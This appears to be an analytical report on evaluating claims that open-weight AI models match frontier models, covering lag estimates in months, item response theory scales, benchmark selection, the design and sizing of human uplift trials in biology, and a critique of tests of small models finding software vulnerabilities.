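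Finally, training adds variation that more tasks cannot reduce. Singh compressed four models with two methods, five times each, changing only the sample of text that guided the compression. In five of eight comparisons, which method performed better depended on the sample. On MMLU, the results varied more between samples than one would expect from the choice of questions. Further training of an open-weight model may vary in a similar way. A match found for one trained copy is evidence about that copy, so a claim about what attackers could achieve by training the model themselves would need several training runs.

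## Claims stated as months behind the frontier

A shortfall of 9 points on CAISI's hacking challenges means little to anyone who doesn't know the challenges, so evaluators often convert gaps into time. "Four months behind" is easy to understand and seems to show how long defenders have to prepare. But it contains a parity claim, because someone first has to decide which older model the candidate matches. The Decoder's headline, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, changed AISI's "perform similarly" to "match" and gave only the low end of AISI's range of 4 to 7 months.

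### How a score becomes a number of months

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

lag = candidate's release date − release date of the older model that it matches.

Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so if the two match, GLM-5.2 was 131 days, or 4.3 months, behind. This lag depends heavily on what counts as a match. The invented results below compare a candidate with four older frontier models.

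| Older model | Release | Candidate's shortfall | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 months earlier | 14 points | 8 to 20 |
| Q | 4 months earlier | 5 points | −1 to 11 |
| R | 6 months earlier | 1 point | −5 to 7 |
| S | 9 months earlier | −7 points | −13 to −1 |

A tester who accepts any older model that isn't significantly better than the candidate would pick Q and report a lag of 4 months. One who requires the candidate to be non-inferior within 10 points would pick R and report 6 months. One who requires the candidate to score at least as high as the older model would pick S and report 9 months.

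Real estimates vary in the same way. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if the open-weight model had needed to score higher than the leading model.

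To apply its rule, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and treated the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples. A model that loses in 94% of the samples therefore counts as a match. This mistakes "no significant difference" for equality, although Epoch AI explained the rule and published both figures. The rule also means that noisier scores shorten the estimated lag, and adding benchmarks would tend to lengthen it even if the models stayed the same.

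Testers also disagree about which older model is the right comparison. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and counted back to the first closed model that scored at least as high. For GLM-5.2, that was GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released 6 months before GLM-5.2.

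Often no older model performs at the same level as the candidate. The invented candidate is better than S and slightly worse than R. It is 9 months behind if we count from S, the newest model it has overtaken, and 6 months behind if we count from R, the first model that was at least as good. Testing on more tasks would not settle which figure is right, because the two measure different things.

### Uneven progress and uncertain dates

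Frontier models don't improve at a steady rate, so the same error in a score can be worth a few days or several months. As a rough rule,

error in the lag ≈ error in the score / monthly improvement of the frontier.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 149.94, which puts it 8 months behind. With another tenth of a point, it would have passed GPT-5. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 in November, the lag would have been less than 5 months. The interval around GLM-5.1's score is almost 10 points wide.

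Release dates are exact, but they may not show when a developer first had a capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts only publicly available closed models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matched it four months after release would be seven months behind the developer. For a claim about misuse, the public date is usually better because most attackers can't access an unreleased model. Mythos Preview is harder to date because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations.

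A candidate model can also have two dates, one for its unveiling and one for the release of its weights. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after unveiling the model so it could finish safety tests. The release date matters more to defenders because attackers can't remove a model's safeguards until they have the weights.

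### AISI's analysis of July 2026

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on its 70 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs. The short tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography, and only 8 of them are at expert level.

| Open model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Like Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Like Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
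| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Like Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The range of 4 to 7 months comes from these results. It reflects differences between models and tests but leaves out the uncertainty in each comparison, so it is not a confidence interval. It also doesn't fit the last cell of the table. Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the hacking frontier when it came out, so V4-Pro trailed the frontier by at least about 7 months on The Last Ones.

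GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, which is better evidence of a match than a similar average. But under the earlier assumptions about repeated attempts, a test of this size can establish a match only to within about 8 points. GLM-5.2 could therefore be several points behind, and how many months that represents depends on how fast the frontier was moving in early 2026.

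AISI also concluded that the gap had narrowed from the earlier range of 6 to 10 months, which covered open models released between January and September 2025. The evidence comes mainly from the short tasks, where the new lags of 4 and 5 months are both below that range. On The Last Ones, the new lags are still around 7 months. The older figures come from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail. The new ones come from only two open models, so a single strong or weak release could change the conclusion.

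As well as the untuned setup for open models and the small number of simulated networks, AISI acknowledges that its results cover only hacking and don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Putting models and tasks on one scale

CAISI estimates lags with an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If students answer different sets of questions, their raw scores are not comparable, but a statistical model can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

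p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then reports ability in points, where a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. A 200-point advantage multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so the stronger model would solve 76% of the tasks that the weaker model solves half the time.

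CAISI can compare an old model with a new one that was tested on different tasks, as long as other models were tested on both sets. This is the main advantage of its method for measuring lags.

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points (95% interval ±28), Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 corresponds to about 14 times the odds. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, and therefore about 8 months behind the frontier.

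For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted one scale for overall capability and another for hacking. The model was 6 months behind overall but only 4 months behind in hacking, where CAISI compared it to the older Opus 4.6. AISI had also chosen Opus 4.6 as the comparison, using different short tasks, which makes the match more credible. The match is still loose, because Opus 4.6 scored 46% on CAISI's 285 capture-the-flag challenges and GLM-5.2 scored 39%. If the scores are independent, the 95% interval for GLM-5.2's 7-point shortfall runs from about −1 to 15 points.

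The lag fell from 8 months for V4 Pro to 6 for GLM-5.2, but the tests also changed, so the fall does not show that open models were catching up. The overall scale for V4 Pro included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which the model did badly, while the scale for GLM-5.2 left that test out.

### When the developer chooses the benchmarks

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show where much of this difference comes from.

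| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 2 |
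| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 5 |

DeepSeek's report did not include the first three benchmarks. On the other six, V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by an average of less than 1 point, even when CAISI runs the tests. Someone who looked only at those six could reasonably report a lag of about 2 months.

This doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results. PortBench is private, so DeepSeek could not have run it. On four of the six benchmarks where the models look alike, both score 90% or more, which leaves little room for a gap. CAISI chose its full set of benchmarks in advance, which protects its overall estimate from the same kind of selection. But its chart contrasting its results with DeepSeek's shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, which exaggerates the contrast. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only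 some of the challenges and filled in the rest with its statistical model.

Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was 2 months old, so the claim implied a lag of at most 2 months. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was more than 4 months old.

### What a single ability score hides

The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it predicts that the model with the higher score will do better on every kind of task. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine benchmarks despite an ability score 199 points lower. Those leads are small and some may be luck, but models do have different strengths. In CAISI's hacking tests, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57% to 41%, but scored lower on the capture-the-flag challenges, 66% to 71%, although the second gap could be chance.

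If two models take the same equally weighted tasks and solve the same number, the formula gives them the same ability, regardless of which tasks they solve. A candidate could therefore match a year-old model at developing exploits and last month's best model at reverse engineering, and its single lag would describe neither skill. For example, Axios reported that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym but trailed it on ExploitBench. Fable 5 was about two months old at the time, so GLM-5.3 had no lag at one skill and a lag of at least two months at the other.

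SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, objects to measuring models from different eras with one fixed set of benchmarks. Tests that challenged the models of 2023 are trivial now, and all of those models would have failed today's tests. SemiAnalysis instead gives the best model of each era a score of 100 and rates its rivals relative to that. Item response theory deals with part of this problem by linking old tests to new ones. But the links are valid only if tasks keep the same order of difficulty for every model, and that order may change when developers shift from training on exam questions to training on long tasks with tools. SemiAnalysis's scores avoid this assumption, but they don't directly give a lag in months, because a score of 90 represents different levels of ability in different eras.

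Another objection is that the result depends on how the domains are weighted. For V4 Pro, CAISI weighted five domains equally, so hacking made up a fifth of the overall score. Outsiders also can't inspect the private tests, though keeping them private keeps the answers out of training data. CAISI defends its simple formula by saying it predicts results well. A more complex formula could estimate each model's ability at each skill separately, but it would need many more tasks per skill. For a claim about a dangerous capability, the separate hacking scale is clearly better than the overall one, and measuring the lag for each stage of an attack would be better still.

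### Putting an interval on a lag

A tester can calculate an interval for a lag with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the tasks. For each sample, the tester re-estimates every model's ability, finds the first closed model at least as able as the candidate, and subtracts that model's release date from the candidate's. The middle 95% of these lags forms the interval. It will often be lopsided, because the lag jumps from one release date to another.

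CAISI draws a straight line through the models that set new records, starting with OpenAI's o1, and shades a 95% band around it. A tester can read across from the candidate's score to the two edges of the band to get an interval for when the trend reached that score. The tester still has to add the uncertainty in the candidate's own score. Record-setting models also probably had some luck on the tests, which makes the frontier look slightly better than it was and the lag look slightly longer.

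For V4 Pro, the sampling error is modest. If GPT-5 has about 800 points, as CAISI's comparison implies, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. An error of 28 points then corresponds to less than a month, or a little over a month if GPT-5's score is equally uncertain. This is too small to explain the difference between 2 months and 8. The choice of benchmarks matters much more, and resampling tasks within the same benchmarks does not measure its effect.

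The tester should therefore also report the lag on each benchmark. *Prediction*, a blog post from the AI company Doubleword, did this for 18 benchmarks. The average lag stayed just under 5 months over the period it covered, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew.

### Estimates since August 2026

Newer estimates range from about 3 to 7 months. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 has the score on Epoch AI's hacking index that closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Raschka's estimate from 3 December, the most recent, uses a general index. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, 93 days behind and Amazon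 Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Open model | Activity | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September | Leading open models | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

Only Barry's estimate is about a dangerous capability, and it is the longest. The shorter estimates are about general capability, so they are poor evidence that open models are 3 months behind in hacking.

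An estimate also needs to state the date it counts back from. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since. The date also matters for GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues likened in late September to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced five months before. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months. Counting back from Barry's article in mid-October gives roughly the date of that announcement, which supports the comparison. If the count starts from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the result is January or February, well before the announcement, and the figure undermines the comparison.

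All of these lags measure how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now, but defenders want to know when an open model will reach today's frontier. Mozilla's figures show that these two intervals can differ. They imply that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they were at the current open level 4.4 months ago. Open models double theirs every 3.9 months, so at that pace they would reach the current closed level in about 3.1 months.

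Such forecasts assume that both trends continue. In June, Doubleword extended the trend on one index and predicted that an open model would match the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index.

A lag also doesn't show whether a model is already good enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Those attacks would be just as dangerous to Firefox users if the best closed models were two years ahead.

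## Comparing how much each model helps a person

A model that turns a Firefox security fix into a working attack has done most of an attacker's job. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials, handle living cells and notice when an experiment is going wrong. CSIS cites these physical bottlenecks as one reason AI has changed hacking faster than the life sciences. The worry in biology is therefore usually about uplift, the help a model gives a person.

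Question sets measure uplift only indirectly. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Experts write these questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

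### When equal scores mean equal help

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something quicker to measure than the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Some surrogates have badly misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Both suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

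A surrogate can also fail because a treatment has effects that the surrogate doesn't capture. The drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72%, but it also raised blood pressure, and more patients died with it than without it. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for trusting a surrogate. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome. For AI models the condition becomes

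P(person succeeds | score, model) = P(person succeeds | score).

The condition can easily fail for two models with equal scores. One might explain each step in plain language and prompt the user for a photo of the experiment, while the other gives correct answers that only a virologist could follow. One might refuse more often than the other when a novice phrases a request clumsily. The condition can also hold for experts but fail for novices, who depend more on clear explanations.

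A gap in scores doesn't guarantee a gap in uplift either. In some biology question sets, the model must mark every true statement in a list and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. If a question has eight statements and errors are independent, a model that judges 95% of statements correctly gets 66% of the questions right, and one that judges 90% correctly gets 43%. A person asking about one statement at a time would see a difference in accuracy of only 5 percentage points.

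The best evidence for a surrogate would come from measuring both the score and the uplift for a set of models, then checking whether models with similar scores give similar help. Without such data, a close score is weak evidence of similar uplift. Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below a closed frontier model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. This suggests the two models know similar things, but not that they would help a novice equally.

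### A trial with three groups

To compare uplift directly, testers would randomly assign participants to work with the reference model, the candidate model or no AI. Everyone would have internet access, the same tasks and the same amount of time. Participants will know whether they have an AI model, but testers can hide which one by putting both behind the same interface.

A study comparing two models also needs a group without AI, to show whether the reference model helps at all. Suppose 5% of people succeed with each model, and 5% also succeed without AI. The candidate has then matched the reference only because the reference gave no help, and a useless chatbot would have matched it too.

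*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had frontier models with novices who had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of the internet to 5 in favour of the models. That whole range is within a 10-point margin, so having only the internet would pass an equivalence test against having frontier models.

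Testers should therefore check that the reference helps before they compare the models. Let r, c and w be the success rates of people with the reference, with the candidate and without AI. The trial has two tests, in this order:

1. Reject r ≤ w, which shows that the reference gives some uplift.
2. Reject (c − w) / (r − w) ≤ q, which shows that the candidate preserves more than a share q of that uplift.

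The order of the tests matters because the fraction in the second test is meaningless if the reference gives no uplift. When r is greater than w, the second test is equivalent to checking that c − [ q × r + (1 − q) × w ] is above zero, as in the earlier comparison with a weak model. Here the trial itself measures the reference's whole advantage, M1, in people.

If the first test fails, the testers have to stop and report that the trial could not establish a match. Each test can use the full 2.5% error rate, because the second counts only if the first passes. Passing both also shows that the candidate gives some uplift of its own, so the testers don't need a separate test for uplift.

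### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 20% of people succeed without AI and 50% succeed with either model. These rates are invented. To preserve half of the 30-point uplift, the candidate's true success rate must be above 35%. With groups of equal size, the number of people per group for 80% power is

n = 7.84 × [ c(1 − c) + q² × r(1 − r) + (1 − q)² × w(1 − w) ] / [ c − q × r − (1 − q) × w ]²,

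where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.04) = 2.76 and the bottom is 0.15², so the trial needs 123 people per group, or 369 in total. The table adds a second invented case in which the tasks are much harder.

| Success without AI | Success with either model | People per group to show that the reference helps | To preserve half the uplift | To preserve 80% |
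|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 36 | 123 | 907 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 | 538 | 4,136 |

Showing that a frontier model helps is much easier than showing that a cheap one helps nearly as much. If the cheap model were slightly worse than the frontier model, with a success rate of 45% in the first case, showing that it preserves half the uplift would take 275 people per group instead of 123.

Testers can recruit fewer people by making the candidate's group the largest, because its success rate has the most influence on the result. In the first case, 166 people with the candidate, 83 with the reference and 66 without AI (315 in total) would do as well as three groups of 123 (369 in total).

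People who drop out can distort the comparison, just as patients who skip their treatment can distort a medical trial, so testers should report the results with and without them.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025. Participants with little or no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled a multistep virology procedure. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers preregistered the design, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

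| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models gave no detectable uplift on the main outcome. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. The difference in cell culture was significant only among regular attenders, and the analysis didn't correct for the number of tasks. Because attendance came after the random assignment, regular attenders in the two groups may also differ in ways other than access to AI.

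Other results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But intermediate steps are surrogates too. The one step at which people with AI were behind was the completion of a task, and they had been ahead at every earlier stage of that task.

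The trial was too small for the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It also didn't compare models with each other. Everyone in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two new models became available partway through. Sorting participants by the model they used most would not give a fair comparison, because people who choose different models may also differ in skill.

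Even if the planned success rates had been right, a trial of this size could not have tested a useful parity claim. Suppose Hong and colleagues had given one group a frontier model and the other a cheap one, and 40% of people had succeeded with each. With about 76 people per group, the smallest margin the trial could have tested with 80% power would have been 22 points, slightly more than the advantage they expected AI to have over the internet. A three-group trial testing whether the cheap model preserved at least half of that advantage would have needed 228 people per group, or 684 in total.

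The trial gives some guidance on what size of uplift would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the study found that AI raised success fivefold. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such estimates could help set a harm-based margin, but they are uncertain. For the original trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates.

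### Novices on computer-based tasks

AI helped much more in a study with no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert score.

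The overall figure of 4.16 may be a ratio of odds rather than a ratio of success rates, because the largest improvement on any one set was about fourfold. If 10% of people succeed without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of 32%, while multiplying the rate itself gives 42%. CSIS's figure of 4.7 for written virology protocols is a ratio of odds.

The study had few participants. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with science and programming experience did the longer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one condition. A sample of ten people provides little information about how much uplift varies from person to person, even if they answer many questions.

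Zhang and colleagues also let participants switch freely among several models, so their study can't show whether a cheap model helps as much as a frontier one. If they had split the 47 people between two models and half had succeeded with each, a pass-or-fail comparison could have supported a margin no smaller than about 41 percentage points.

The alternating design would suit a comparison of models. Each person could use both models on different questions, in random order, which would remove much of the variation between people. The design works less well in a laboratory, because someone who learns a technique with one model still knows it when they switch to the other.

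AI models working alone often did better than novices who had their help. This is strong evidence that a model's own score is a poor measure of what a person achieves with it. It also means a trial with novices may miss a difference between two models. If novices can use only a small part of either model's capability, a frontier model and a cheap one may help them equally, even if an expert would get much more from the frontier model. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organizations and states can each accomplish, and researchers who find equal uplift should likewise state which people the finding applies to.

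### SaferAI's claim about GLM-5.2

Recent parity claims in biology rest on tests of models working alone. In summer 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. According to The Next Web, which relays a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. The article opens with the claim that open models "have nearly caught the frontier on capability".

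The biology half of this claim concerns tasks that SaferAI set for the models, so it is evidence about a surrogate for how much each model helps a person. "A few months behind" could mean that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.7, which was about two months older, or some still older model that the article doesn't name. The article gives no biology scores or margin that would show which is meant.

Refusals also make the comparison harder. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. If Opus 4.7 also refused biology tasks and SaferAI counted those refusals as failures, GLM-5.2, which refused none, would look closer to Opus 4.7 than it was.

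Government tests don't provide the missing comparison. AISI's lag estimate covers only hacking. CAISI's biology finding, on NIST's website, is that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive questions than those of the US models it was compared with. This shows what the model will answer, but not how useful the answers are.

Developers rely on question sets too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with twelve open models and concludes that it has a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons. This comparison suits a claim that releasing Beam adds little risk, but it can't show how Beam compares with closed frontier models. On some of the tests, three AI models graded the answers, and all three were versions of models in the comparison. If they gave higher grades to answers like their own, the existing models would score too high and Beam would seem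 to add less risk than it does.

Four of the question sets in that report also appear in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers could check the surrogate by having novices answer these questions with one model at a time and comparing the uplift with each model's own score.

### Whether a human trial is worth the cost

Human trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to more than 22,000 hours of paid time. The 684-person version would take about 100,000 hours. Their results appeared six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already available. A human trial would have been too slow to inform the decision to release OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but the testing group SecureBio evaluated the model before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access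 on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered the final report on 13 November.

A slow trial is less of a problem when the claim is about an open-weight model, because people can keep using the same weights for years. The frontier model used as the reference is more likely to be withdrawn, so testers would need its developer to keep it available until the trial ends.

Withholding AI from some participants raises little ethical difficulty, unlike withholding a proven drug, but the trial may teach people skills they could misuse. Hong and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials, had an ethics board approve the protocol, and asked biosecurity and national security experts to weigh the risks of publishing. If a trial compared models, attackers could also learn from its results which free model is most useful. Researchers might have to give the full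 results to governments and publish only a summary.

Given these costs, testers can use question sets to choose which pairs of models to study further, then compare those pairs in a three-group study on computer-based tasks. A laboratory trial makes sense when a major decision depends on the result, such as lifting biological safeguards because an open model supposedly helps people just as much. Without such a trial, a developer can reasonably say that two models have similar biological knowledge, but not that they help novices equally in a laboratory.

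If automated laboratories become widely available and models take over more of the laboratory work, an attacker's skill may matter less, and comparing the models directly may be better evidence of the danger. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test, using harmless organisms, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

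## Did small models match Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities?

Finding software flaws needs no laboratory and often no skilled user, so tests of models working alone are better evidence of this ability than of biological capabilities. Stanislav Fort used such tests to support an influential claim that small models matched Mythos on the flaws in Anthropic's Mythos announcement. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He published his results on 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement.

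### What AISLE tested

AISLE's first two tests used flaws described in Anthropic's announcement: a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Fort gave eight cheap models the function that contained each flaw and some context, such as which values arrive from the network. For OpenBSD, the prompt also named a kind of behaviour to consider. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. A third test used a short public exercise in which the code looks vulnerable but is safe.

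All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, which costs 11 cents per million tokens. On OpenBSD, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust. Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible plans, but no model produced the step he considered creative in Mythos's attack. AISLE didn't test any of the plans.

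Soon afterwards, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions three times on each model. The six models that completed every run were right in 18 of 18 runs on the vulnerable code but only 6 of 18 on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in both versions every time, so their answers couldn't be used to tell whether the function was safe.

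Fort acknowledged these limits. He called the models' performance "an upper bound" on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and wrote that the experiments "do not demonstrate that open models can autonomously discover and weaponize" the FreeBSD flaw. He also said Mythos was almost certainly very capable.

### How others retold it

Most of these limits went unmentioned as the result spread. Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* reported that AISLE "was able to replicate the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found", but distinguished finding a flaw from turning it into an attack. A later post on the same blog, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), narrowed the claim to "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes". A forum post was titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, and commenters soon objected that AISLE had isolated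 the code and that the models had raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs.

Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* counted the experiment twice. It first credited the result to Hugging Face's chief executive, who was quoting Fort, and then listed Fort's test as another, similar finding. A reader pointed out the mistake in the comments. *Against credulous AI hype* called the work an "independent analysis", although AISLE sells a product that competes with Anthropic's.

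Fort's summary had encouraged the broader reading by saying that AISLE had tested "the specific vulnerabilities Anthropic showcases", without saying that there were only two. On its website, AISLE still introduces the article by saying that most of the models "found the same bugs", which is true of the FreeBSD bug but not the OpenBSD one.

### Applying the standards

The April tests establish only Fort's narrowest claim, that small models can recover much of the analysis once somebody has isolated the right function. They don't establish his broader conclusion that AI good enough to discover vulnerabilities is already widely accessible, or the stronger suggestion in the retellings that small models match Mythos.

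Fort didn't run the test on Mythos, the reference model, or set a margin for what would count as a match. He chose the two flaws because Mythos had found them, which in effect gives Mythos a perfect score, so the small models can only tie or lose. The test also leaves out any flaws that they would find and Mythos would miss, and it doesn't show how many attempts Mythos needed.

Fort's tests were also narrow. He divides the work into searching a codebase, detecting a flaw in the right piece of code, weeding out false alarms, writing a fix and, for attackers, building an exploit. His tests mainly covered detection. They used two flaws, both in the networking code of an operating system, while Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of flaws across many kinds of software.

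Even the smallest model passed the FreeBSD test, so that test couldn't have shown a gap between models. The OpenBSD test could have shown one, and seven of the eight models fell short on it. Frontier models took only the third test, the exercise with safe code, where Fort saw small models beating larger ones. But OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in all three of their runs, while four of the eight cheap models failed, and a single exercise can't establish a trend in either direction.

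Elicitation probably biased the results in both directions. The isolated functions and hints made the task easier than the one Mythos had faced, but the small models had no tools and no chance to check their answers. Fort expected tools to narrow the gap. He may be right, but we can't determine the net effect from these tests.

The tests also cover few distinct tasks. Testing eight models on one flaw still covers only one task, and a model that passes a single task could have a true success rate as low as 5%. If a model is correct in three runs out of three, the lower bound on its success rate is again 37%, and that bound applies only to the flaw tested. The 36 runs on vulnerable and repaired code all concern the same function.

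### From single functions to whole files

Ten days after Fort's article, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much isolating the function had helped. Semgrep gave five models the same two flaws. Each model had eight runs with the whole file and eight with only the relevant function. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding at least partly matched the right flaw.

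| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | up to 7 | 0 | up to 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

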